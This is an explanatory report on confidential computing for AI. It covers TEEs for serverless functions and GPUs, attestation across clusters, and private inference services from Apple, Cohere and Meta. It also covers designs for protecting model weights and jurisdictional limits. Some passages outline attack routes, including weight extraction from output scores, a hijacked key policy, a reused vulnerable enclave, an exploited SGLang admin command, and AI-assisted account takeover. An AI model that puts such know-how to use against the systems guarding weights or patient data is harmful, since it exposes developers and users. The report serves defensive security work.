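Sabanic and colleagues built a system called Hacher that starts one confidential virtual machine and runs many isolated functions inside it. It uses the four privilege levels that AMD's SEV-SNP provides within a virtual machine. A small program, the trusted monitor, runs at the highest level and the functions run one level below. An ordinary Linux system runs lower still, where it can pass on requests but can't read the functions' memory. A request goes through the following steps:

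1. Before the first request, the function's owner attests the monitor and gives it the function's private key and a list of approved measurements.
2. The monitor loads a template containing, for example, the Python language and its libraries. It checks the template's measurement, lets it finish its start-up work and makes its memory read-only.
3. When a request arrives, the monitor creates a new process from the template. The process shares the template's memory and receives its own copy of a page only when it tries to change that page.
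4. The monitor decrypts the user's input, and the function processes it.
5. The monitor measures the input and output, adds its stored measurements of the template and the function, and signs a report. It returns the report with the encrypted answer.

Sharing memory cut the time to create a process from 66 milliseconds to 0.11 milliseconds. A function could start in about 10 milliseconds from a loaded template, or in 2.4 seconds if the monitor had to load the template first. By the researchers' figures, 500 empty functions would share 147 MB and need another 60 KB each, for a total of about 177 MB. This is roughly a thousandth of what separate confidential virtual machines used.

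Reusing measurements cut measurement time from about 1.1 seconds to 0.25 milliseconds. The prototype didn't use the processor's built-in hashing circuits, so the saving would probably be smaller in an implementation that did. Niroula and colleagues cite earlier work in which the whole attestation process took under 10 milliseconds. That figure and the 1.1 seconds probably cover different steps, since hashing a large file takes much longer than signing a short report.

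Hacher also reduces the trusted code from about 4.8 million lines to 1.1 million, because that code no longer includes the guest's Linux kernel. On standard test functions, the first request took 85% less time than in a separate confidential virtual machine, or 93% less if the template was already loaded. Later requests took 15% less time. These times exclude calculating measurements, which would add about a second when the monitor has to load a template.

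The researchers then simulated 100 servers handling about 4.1 million requests, based on records from Microsoft's Azure. The median request waited 5 milliseconds with Hacher and 489 seconds with separate confidential virtual machines. A single machine starts far faster than that, so most of the longer wait came from a queue that kept growing. Slow starts can badly delay requests on a busy platform, but a real operator would add servers long before waits became that long.

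#### What Hacher leaves unsolved

Hacher's virtual machine takes about four seconds longer to set up than an ordinary confidential one. The monitor can prepare memory in advance to avoid delays later, but preparing 16 GB adds 238 seconds. The operator would have to start these machines well before it needs them, which is awkward when demand rises suddenly.

All functions share one of the four privilege levels, and the monitor keeps them apart with page tables. A flaw in the monitor could therefore expose every function in the virtual machine. This matters less if only the hospital uses the virtual machine. Niroula and colleagues recommend a similar but simpler arrangement, which runs several copies of the same function in one confidential virtual machine. Four copies of their image-recognition function needed 2.9 GB in a single virtual machine, compared with 9 GB in four separate ones without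 merging.

Hacher's encryption also lets the function's owner decrypt the data sent to it. If the developer owned the function, it could decrypt the hospital's records. Sabanic and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. They confirmed that outsiders could not read the data, but only if the function's owner was not counted as an outsider. Anyone who stole the function's private key could also decrypt any earlier requests they had recorded. The design doesn't address physical attacks or side channels.

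The largest gap for AI is that Sabanic and colleagues describe no support for GPUs. In a confidential virtual machine, the GPU driver normally runs in the Linux kernel, which Hacher deliberately leaves out of its trusted code. Supporting a GPU would probably mean adding that large, complex driver to the trusted code, which would undo some of the reduction in its size. The hospital could use Hacher for the functions that read prescriptions and look up allergies, but would have to run the language model elsewhere.

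### Loading a large model

*Efficient Function-as-a-Service for Large Language Models with TIDAL* (2025) finds that, even without a TEE, cold starts are slow mainly because the language model has to be prepared in the server's memory and copied to the GPU. It also finds that general-purpose templates, which reuse the saved state of an earlier function, are mostly ineffective for language models. A version of Hacher that supported GPUs would therefore still need a better way to load weights.

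Confidential mode makes the copy to the GPU much slower, because the processor has to encrypt the weights. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the encrypted link carried about 10 GB per second and the unprotected link 51.6. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so the copy would take

140 ÷ 10 = 14 seconds with protection

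140 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 2.7 seconds without it

The same benchmark also lists a protected speed of only 3.5 GB per second, without explaining the difference. At that speed the copy would take 40 seconds.

More processor threads don't help, because only about one core encrypts data for each GPU at a time. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. Each GPU has its own encrypted connection, though, so a model divided among several GPUs should load faster. Storage can also be slower than the encrypted link. Reading the weights from a disk or network at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, and encryption adds little to that if the system sends weights to the GPU while it is still reading the rest.

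The processor and GPU must also pass attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured this at 1.16 seconds for an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200. Adding these figures gives a rough idea of the hospital's wait, although they come from different machines.

| Step | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Start the virtual machine | 3.7 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
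| Attest the processor and GPU | None | 1.2 seconds |
| Copy 140 GB of weights to the GPU | 2.7 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Total | 6.4 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The total excludes the time needed to read the weights from storage and start the serving software. A doctor who had to wait this long for a warning might prescribe the drug without it.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* measures how confidential computing affects a server that repeatedly loads models. The researchers ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on an H100 that could hold only one at a time. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered about 70% of requests in time with confidential computing off and 50% with it on. With an 80-second deadline, both figures were above 90%. Once a model was loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in either mode, so the researchers traced most of the slowdown to loading.

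The hospital could avoid these delays by keeping the model loaded, but it would pay for an idle GPU at night. It could still use serverless functions for the smaller steps, which don't need a GPU.

### Confidential Containers and the Kubernetes administrator

Operators who manage containers with Kubernetes can add TEEs through Confidential Containers, an open-source project. It builds on Kata Containers, which runs each container inside its own lightweight virtual machine. Confidential Containers runs that virtual machine inside a TEE and adds software for attestation. NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser described how this works with GPUs in a 2025 talk reported by Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure.

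The customer keeps the same container image and changes a setting so that Kubernetes runs it in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's software connects the GPU to that machine and provides the driver. After attestation, a key broker releases the keys to the weights, data and storage. The customer can choose this setting for individual workloads, so the hospital could protect its drug checker and leave a public website in an ordinary container.

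Giving each container its own virtual machine also avoids having several containers share one attestation report. But every new container again has the slow start and extra memory use that Sabanic and colleagues measured. The project therefore suits a model server that runs for days better than a function that runs for half a second.

A Kubernetes administrator can normally use the command *kubectl exec* to open a session inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues also point out that if the confidential virtual machine accepts this command, the administrator can enter the protected area without breaking any encryption. The hospital's attestation check would not reveal a login after start-up.

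EnclaveX attests the application as well as the virtual machine. A module in the guest's kernel measures the program, and a key broker releases keys only to a program that passes this check. An administrator who opens another session doesn't receive those keys. EnclaveX also turns off the features that would let the administrator copy the program's memory to a file.

The extra check took about 15 milliseconds, and the researchers found no measurable effect on a language model's speed beyond that of confidential mode. However, they used a pre-production server, so they skipped part of Intel's signature check and ignored GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise. EnclaveX also relies on the virtual machine's memory encryption, which doesn't separate the programs inside the machine from each other. An administrator who exploited a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel could probably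 still read patient records. Two of the four researchers work for Scontain, which makes the software EnclaveX is built on.

All these tests used a single server with one H200. EnclaveX addresses a real problem for clusters managed with Kubernetes, but it provides no evidence about jobs that span servers.

### Attesting every server in a job

If the hospital and developer adapt a model on 100 servers with eight GPUs each, the job needs 100 confidential virtual machines. Someone must check 100 processor reports and 800 GPU reports before releasing the keys to the weights and the patient archive. The servers must also verify one another's identity, or an operator could add an unprotected machine to the job and receive readable data from the others.

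The checks can run at the same time, so they need not take much longer than one check. Reliability is harder. Because the servers in a training run wait for one another, one that fails attestation can stop the whole job. If each server had a 99.9% chance of passing, all 1,000 servers in a very large job would pass on the first attempt only about 37% of the time:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

A server can fail attestation without having been attacked, for example because it missed a firmware update or because the service that checks certificates is unavailable. The cluster therefore needs spare servers that have already passed attestation, and a scheduler that can replace a failed server with one of them. Letting the job continue with an unchecked server would defeat the purpose of attestation.

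### Moving data between servers

Confidential mode blocks the remote direct memory access (RDMA) that normally speeds up transfers between servers, because the network card is outside the protected area. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, data must instead go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU.

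Data sent between GPUs on different servers crosses the encrypted link between processor and GPU twice. Each crossing runs at about 10 GB per second, less than half the 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second that one of Isambard-AI's network connections reached. The processors must also encrypt the data before sending it between servers. This route also affects services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, because they must send the KV cache between the two.

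Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, explain why encryption can be so costly in training. They studied a common method in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and trains on different data. The GPUs then combine their changes by passing pieces around a ring. If there are *n* GPUs and they combine their changes in *k* batches per training step, each GPU performs

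4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. For the largest model in the study, a version of GPT-2 that used 142 batches, this came to 1,704 operations per step on four GPUs. Each step took 41.6 times as long as without encryption. The average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for the largest model to about three times.

These figures are far too high for current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software on one server. Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic in hardware, and training on one Blackwell server typically takes only 10% to 13% longer in confidential mode. But NVLink encryption doesn't cover data that leaves the server through an ordinary network card, and the number of exchanges still grows with the number of GPUs. Neither study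 measured a job across several servers, so the single-server figure is a poor guide to the slowdown on a cluster.

#### Protecting a whole rack

NVIDIA's newer approach enlarges the protected area. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and the company advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to protect CPUs, GPUs and NVLink together at this scale. A job that fits within 72 GPUs could exchange data over encrypted NVLink and avoid the slow detour.

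Larger jobs would still have to send data over the network between racks. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's claim that its network encryption runs at up to 800 gigabits per second. Encryption at that speed would remove one bottleneck, but the GPU and network card also need a protected way to exchange data directly. Trusted I/O could provide this if both devices supported it.

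Attestation also becomes more complicated, because the customer has to check a rack's processors, GPUs and switches as one system. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists this as a challenge in a June talk on NVIDIA's approach to multi-server jobs.

### Why training is harder to protect than running a model

In principle, TEEs could protect a model from its first training run through daily use. Running a finished model is the easier place to start, because it often needs only one server and its software changes less often. Training would require larger changes to the infrastructure. The operator would have to add confidential virtual machines, change the scheduler and find a secure way to give each machine its keys. The job would also have to encrypt its checkpoints before writing them to shared storage.

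Training would also be harder to debug. When a run slows down or produces strange results, engineers normally inspect the program's memory and time each GPU operation. Confidential mode restricts the tools for doing this because an attacker could use them too. On the Blackwell server, the usual GPU timer sometimes returned negative numbers, and NVIDIA's profiler could not trace GPU activity. Timing individual commands required a debug mode that would not be suitable for a job with real patient records.

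Faults can also be mistaken for the slowdown caused by protection. After some tests, a confidential GPU showed full utilization while working more slowly than normal. One early run appeared to lose 16% of its speed when the true loss was 2%, and the researchers had to restart the system between runs to get reliable results. On a cluster with hundreds of servers, a fault like this on one GPU could slow the whole job and be difficult to find.

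The hospital and developer could avoid some of these problems by first testing the training program on invented records with protection off, then running it on the real archive with protection on. The test would catch ordinary programming mistakes but miss faults that appear only in confidential mode or only with real data, so they should also try a short protected run before reserving the whole cluster.

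## Keeping model weights and user data secret in real services

Several companies already run finished models inside TEEs, with two aims. One is to hide users' data from the service, which for the hospital means hiding patient records from the developer and the operator. The other is to hide the developer's weights from whoever hosts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these aims as independent because a service can achieve either without the other. A company that runs its own model in its own data centre may need to protect only the users' data, while a developer that installs its model in the hospital's basement mainly has to protect the weights.

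### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small AI models locally and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In June 2026 the company extended PCC to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the new servers, which combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Like the hospital, Apple now has to protect private data on machines that another company runs.

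PCC has the same five requirements on both kinds of server.

| Requirement | What it means | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The service uses a request only to answer it, then keeps nothing | A store of old prompts that someone could steal |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technology enforces the promises | A manager quietly relaxing a privacy policy |
| No privileged runtime access | Administrators have no way into a running server | An engineer reading prompts while fixing a fault |
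| Non-targetability | Attackers cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system | Someone steering a politician's requests to a hacked server |
| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check which software the servers run | A secret version that saves prompts |

Non-targetability means that an intruder who controls one server can read what arrives there but can't arrange for a particular person's data to arrive. Meta also pursues this goal in Private Processing, its own TEE service, and Help Net Security's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) explains the method. The glasses identify themselves with anonymous tokens, which they fetch at random times so that Meta can't match a token to an account. Another company then relays the request, and a gateway chooses the server.

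Users of a confidential virtual machine normally don't have to trust the host's software. Apple nevertheless counts everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, and applies its rules on transparency and administrators' access to all of it. It does so because software outside the virtual machine can still attack through side channels. Researchers have reconstructed prompts this way, using memory access patterns.

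Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple can add entries, but altering an old one would leave cryptographic evidence. The ledger is meant to expose tampering in the supply chain, such as a substituted server. It should also work as a list of approved processors, though such lists don't protect against someone stealing a listed machine's key.

Apple therefore requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for any component that could leak users' data. Someone who extracted an Intel key with the TEE.fail attack would also have to forge a second company's signature. Apple doesn't specify which vendors' roots of trust attest which component. If one of the vendors is Google, which makes the Titan chip and runs the servers, requiring a second root of trust adds less protection against Google.

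Other measures limit the damage from a bug. A separate process handles the first, riskiest step of reading data from the network. PCC frequently restarts the software that several users share, and it keeps its attested keys in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

Apple promises to publish every program that runs on these servers, along with research tools, and to give researchers in its bounty programme access to live machines. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced similar tools and a security guide for the original service. Users still depend on Apple's judgement, because their devices accept any software that Apple has signed. A harmful version would be on public record, but somebody would have to examine it to discover the problem.

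The Google servers did not start with all of these protections, which Apple planned to phase in during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) still described the service as a preview in July and reported that Apple would update its security guide later in the year. Researchers need that update to judge the new servers because the 2024 guide describes Apple's own chips.

PCC runs Apple's own features, so the hospital can't install its drug checker there. InfoQ reports that Google separately announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, the NVIDIA card that encrypts its own memory. These machines would be closer to what the hospital needs.

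### Cohere's Model Vault

Model Vault gives each business customer a dedicated copy of one of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the company added an encrypted version in September 2026 at no extra charge. This version runs the model in a confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Prompts and answers stay encrypted as they travel between the customer's computer and the virtual machine.

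| | PCC on Google Cloud | Model Vault, encrypted version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People with Apple devices | Companies that rent a Cohere model |
| Machines | Shared by many users | Dedicated to one customer |
| Processor's TEE | Intel TDX | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP |
| Who checks the server | The user's device | The customer, with help from an Intel service |
| Access to the software | Apple promises to publish all programs | Cohere plans to release the full serving software |

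Dedicated machines protect the hospital from other tenants, but they also let an attacker know which machines hold its records. PCC instead mixes each user's requests with those of many others, which makes it hard to single out one user.

Cohere returns an attestation report with every answer, but Kerner could not determine whether the service runs a new check for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere's documentation is more reassuring because it describes customers' software checking the attestation result before sending anything.

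The documentation also describes Cohere's code as open, but Kerner reports that the full serving software was still to be released. The hospital should ask which parts of the code it can read today and whether Cohere has anything like Apple's ledger or second root of trust.

### The dispute over encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can read it. WhatsApp uses this encryption, but its owner, Meta, also offers AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, that need more computing power than a phone has. For these features, WhatsApp sends the messages to Private Processing, Meta's service for running AI inside TEEs. In May 2026 Meta added Incognito Chat, in which users talk to its chatbot inside a TEE. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* welcomes the change from protection by contract to protection built into the system's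 architecture.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is unconvinced that TEEs resolve the conflict between AI and secure messaging. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, September 2026) contrasts TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps provide a mathematical guarantee that the messaging company can't read messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device.

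An article published by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, lists three promises that a service like Meta's must keep at the same time: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the expected software, and the user's device can verify both remotely. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg, who wrote the article, argues that these promises rest on "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. Researchers writing for Tech Policy Press also found that TEEs can't match the strict guarantees of end-to-end encryption.

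Trail of Bits, a security company, audited Meta's system before it launched. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is the best response to EFF's article, although it was published five months earlier. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Four of the 28 show how a server can pass attestation and still expose its users' data.

| Flaw | How an attacker could use it | Meta's fix |
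|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after taking its fingerprint | An insider at Meta could use a setting to load a program that copies messages | Strict limits on what settings may contain |
| The fingerprint left out the hypervisor's description of the hardware | A hostile hypervisor could invent a device with access to private memory | Start-up software that checks the description |
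| The user's app believed the firmware's own statement of its version | Old, faulty firmware could pose as new | A comparison with AMD's signed certificate |
| Attestation reports had no random number from the user's app | Someone who broke into one server once could reuse its report indefinitely | A random value from each connection |

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave an explanation for each. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built the system rather than to TEEs themselves. It concludes that TEEs can make AI features private if engineers get hundreds of details right.

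The audit supports both sides, because it shows that outside experts can find such flaws in time but also that a rich company with skilled engineers made eight serious mistakes. With end-to-end encryption, even a hostile server cannot read the text of a message, so EFF is right that a TEE offers less protection.

How much that matters depends on the alternative. If a WhatsApp user does without summaries, no server ever reads the messages, so the feature adds a risk. EFF wants users to have an easy way to turn AI features off, but one person's choice may not be enough, because everyone's messages may go to the server if another group member asks for a summary. The hospital, by contrast, needs a large model, and its alternative is an ordinary server where administrators can read every record, so a TEE makes its records safer.

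### How Anthropic's design hides the weights

The services described so far mainly protect users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide also covers hiding the model weights from the operator. It is a reference design for engineers to adapt and does not describe how Anthropic runs its own models.

The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key held by a key management service. With this method, called envelope encryption, the service never has to process the large file of weights. The operator can keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage.

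When a server needs the model, the key service checks the server's attestation report, as Confidential AI's broker does, and sends the data key in a form that only the server's TEE can read. On a server with an H100, readable weights are then in both the processor's TEE and the GPU's protected memory. The guide also describes a simpler option in which the GPU obtains the key itself. The processor would then only forward ciphertext, and its software would not need a TEE.

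The program that decrypts the weights contains no secrets of its own, because all three parties must be able to read its code. It can load and run many different models, so the developer can release a new one without changing the program, and the hospital doesn't have to approve a new fingerprint each time.

The weights start out in readable form on the cluster where the developer trained them, and copying them there would be easier for a thief than breaking into a TEE. The guide suggests destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE. Destroying the copies is inconvenient for a developer that wants to keep improving the model, and training inside a TEE has the practical problems already described.

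#### Where to keep the key

The key service becomes an obvious target, and each of the three places where a developer could run it has a drawback.

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's cloud | It often has built-in support for checking TEEs | The operator could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer owns | The operator has no control over it | The developer must build it securely and protect its internet connection |
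| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

The first option is the most convenient, but the weights can be stolen without attacking the TEE. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account in the operator's cloud can find the encrypted weights in storage, look up which key protects them, and change the key's policy to give themselves access.

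#### Risks that the design adds

If the developer replaces a faulty version of the loader but forgets to remove the old version's fingerprint from the key service's policy, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the fault and collect the weights. The guide calls this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". A policy that accepts a TEE in debugging mode also puts the weights at risk, because that mode lets the operator watch the program.

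The loader also must communicate through a host that may be hostile. Any bug in how it reads a message, looks up an internet address or checks a certificate gives the host's operator a chance to attack. This is a good reason to keep the loader small and leave out libraries it doesn't need.

The size of the weights causes a less obvious problem. Encryption methods have limits on how much data one key can safely protect, and AES-GCM can encrypt only about 69 GB in a single message. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB, so a developer would have to split them into at least 12 pieces:

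810 ÷ 69 ≈ 11.7

Each encrypted piece needs its own starting value. A developer that encrypts many models or versions with one key has more chances to reuse a starting value by mistake, which weakens the encryption.

A thief can also copy the encrypted file now and wait for a way to decrypt it. The weaknesses in current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this more pressing, although nobody outside the two companies has said whether they affect the methods used here. The risk is greater for the hospital than for the developer, because patients' records stay sensitive for decades, while a model loses much of its commercial value as better ones appear.

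Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. This suits a server that loads a model once and runs for weeks, but it would be awkward on a serverless platform, which may need the key at every cold start.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that sends its model to a customer's own servers normally has only a contract to protect the weights. In September 2026, the confidential computing company Opaque released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for enforcing some of the contract's terms with hardware. The developer signs a statement of the conditions a machine must meet to decrypt the weights, and a key broker releases the key only to machines that meet them. The developer can later withdraw permission, which stops the broker from releasing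 the key again but can't erase copies of the weights that someone has already made.

Opaque has tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers. It also built its software twice, independently, and got identical results for 5,948 files.

The public test is much less demanding, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out. It has 91 cases, and a passing result shows that the code follows the rules of the standard. It doesn't show that any hardware is secure, for several reasons:

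- The test uses made-up attestation evidence and made-up root certificates.
- It skips the cryptographic check of the GPU entirely.
- In the accompanying demonstration, the broker and the program asking for the key run together in one ordinary process.
- The key in that demonstration is a placeholder.

A developer would have to run a separate test on the customer's machines. Even then, the broker can't distinguish a genuine report from one that an attacker signed with a stolen hardware key. Opaque acknowledges this and cites published research on physical attacks.

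That limit matters most in the situation Opaque designed the standard for. A customer with the servers in its own building is well placed to extract a hardware key, although an Opaque executive says WCM "protects the model from the customer". WCM would stop an honest hospital from running the model on the wrong machine by mistake and make casual copying much harder. A developer whose model is worth billions of dollars should not rely on it against a determined customer.

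### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But weights have leaked through people who were allowed to have them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. WCM addresses this kind of leak.

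DCOD's *Cybersécurité* (2026) describes a September 2026 case in which researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help them combine two flaws and take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. In less than 72 hours, they showed that they could reach an internal code repository by impersonating employees, without having to defeat any encryption. Reaching code is different from copying model weights, which developers can store and guard separately.

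The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. Stealing a model means copying it, which leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The theft reported in Tianjin allegedly went on for months.

### TEEs in RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) to help developers decide how much protection a model needs. Each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker.

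| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, RAND recommends the top two levels for models with dangerous capabilities and strongly recommends using TEEs to reach them, on three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks. The key to the weights must be created and stored inside the TEE, which rules out the first two locations for the key service. The code must be fixed in advance, audited to confirm that it doesn't leak the weights, and signed.

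A careful developer could meet the second and third conditions today, but could not meet the first with TDX, SEV-SNP and the H100 alone, because their makers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models. Guards, locked rooms and tamper detection have to protect against those attacks, so a TEE in a customer's building falls far short of SL4.

Nevo and colleagues treat TEEs as one defence among many. They also advise developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, watch for malicious insiders and hire outside experts to try to steal them. For SL5, they recommend a permanent team that searches for unknown flaws in the systems guarding the weights, including the TEE.

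Some of these defences still work when a TEE fails. A server that only answers questions sends out very little data compared with the size of its model. If the developer limited its outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second, copying 810 GB of weights would take seven and a half days:

810 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10⁷ = 648,000 seconds

At roughly four bytes per token, the same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, which is more than enough for a hospital.

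### Leaks that TEEs do not stop

#### Imitating a model from its answers

A customer can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This method is called distillation. The copy has different weights but may do the same job almost as well. A TEE can't prevent this, because its purpose is to deliver those answers to the customer safely.

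A model's answers can sometimes reveal some of its actual weights too. In its last layer, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores but only a few thousand numbers in the list, so the scores vary in only *h* independent dimensions. Someone who collects more than *h* full sets of scores can calculate *h* and then recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) did this to two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

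The attack recovers one layer out of many, and a service can block it by restricting access to the scores. Distillation is harder to block because it needs only the model's ordinary text output. Developers can limit how many questions each customer asks, but recognising a suspicious pattern usually requires reading the prompts, which a private service can't do.

#### Stolen credentials

Attestation identifies a machine and its software but not the person using them. An intruder with a doctor's password can ask the drug checker about any patient that doctor may look up, and the TEE will encrypt the answer and send it to the intruder. The service therefore needs two-factor authentication and narrow permissions as much as it would on an ordinary server.

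#### Approved code that leaks

Three companies that offer private AI services had this kind of trouble in November 2026, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes each case.

Phala, whose engineers measured the B300's slowdown, left a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. After Moore's results, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. Attackers also broke into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

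The weakness at NEAR AI was in SGLang, the serving program inside the TEE, while the TEE itself worked. SGLang has a command for updating the model's weights that can also run new code. An administrator's password should protect this command, but NEAR AI never set one. A second bug, in the company's own software, let requests from outside reach the administrators' commands, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used one of these commands to run malicious code. Customers would not have learned of the problem from the fingerprint, because the faulty program was the approved one.

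Venice resells such services and encrypts users' prompts all the way to the TEE. The TEE needs a key to encrypt its answer, but that key is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server replaces it every time. An insider at Venice could therefore insert their own key and read the answers.

Anyone could inspect much of this software, but few people did so thoroughly. Miller knows of only one professional audit, of the dstack toolkit in 2025. Volunteers had noticed NEAR AI's missing password in August but not the two other flaws that made it dangerous. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the problem at Venice. Publishing code only makes an audit possible, so the hospital should ask who has carried one out.

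Services can also expose data in ordinary logs. A program might write a prompt to an error report when it crashes, and an approved program that does this will pass every check. Removing such logs leaves engineers with less information when something breaks. On Private Processing, Meta's staff can't see memory, prompts or answers, so they rely on overall figures such as processor use and network delays. The hospital would have to accept slower repairs for this protection.

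#### A compromised build

An audit of the source code, however thorough, doesn't protect against tampering with the tools that compile it. An attacker who controls the developer's build server could add a few lines that copy the weights or the patient records. The developer would then publish the altered program's fingerprint as the approved one, and every machine running that program would pass attestation.

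Comparing independent builds would reveal the change only if the build is exactly repeatable, which Trail of Bits found that Meta had not fully achieved. The comparison also fails if everyone downloads the same infected compiler or library, because they will all produce the same harmful program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about Intel's SGX. The speakers found that developers were downloading build tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone in control of that connection could have replaced the tools and, through them, the programs inside the enclaves.

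## Whose law applies where the computation runs

Encryption, attestation and audits protect the hospital's records from intruders and from people who break their promises. They offer less protection when a court orders the operator to hand over records, or a ministry orders the developer to switch off the model. Which courts and ministries can do this depends on where the computation runs, and "where" can mean four different places. Suppose the hospital is in Germany and the operator is an American company with a data centre in Frankfurt.

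| What is located | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Frankfurt | German authorities can search the building |
| The operator's headquarters | United States | American courts can give the company orders |
| The decryption keys | The hospital, the operator or a TEE | Only someone with the keys can produce readable records |
| The patients and their hospital | Germany | EU data protection law applies to the records |

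Operators often promise data residency, meaning that data will stay in a named country or region, but this promise covers only the server's location.

### What an American court can demand

American prosecutors sought emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* describes how Congress ended the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Under the act's key clause, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, a provider must disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The US Department of Justice regards this as a long-established principle that the act made explicit.

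The Frankfurt data centre is therefore within reach of an American court. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry came to the same conclusion about data centres in the EU, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026).

Under this power, prosecutors need a warrant from a judge to obtain the contents of communications, based on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They are therefore more likely to request one suspect's records than the hospital's whole archive. American intelligence agencies have a separate power, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to collect data on people who aren't US citizens. Scott (2026) explains in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that European privacy advocates object more strongly to the section 702 power.

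### What EU law allows the hospital to send

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Article 48 recognises a foreign court's order to hand over such data only if the order is based on an international agreement, although other grounds in the GDPR may still permit the transfer. The operator could therefore receive an American order that EU law forbids it to obey.

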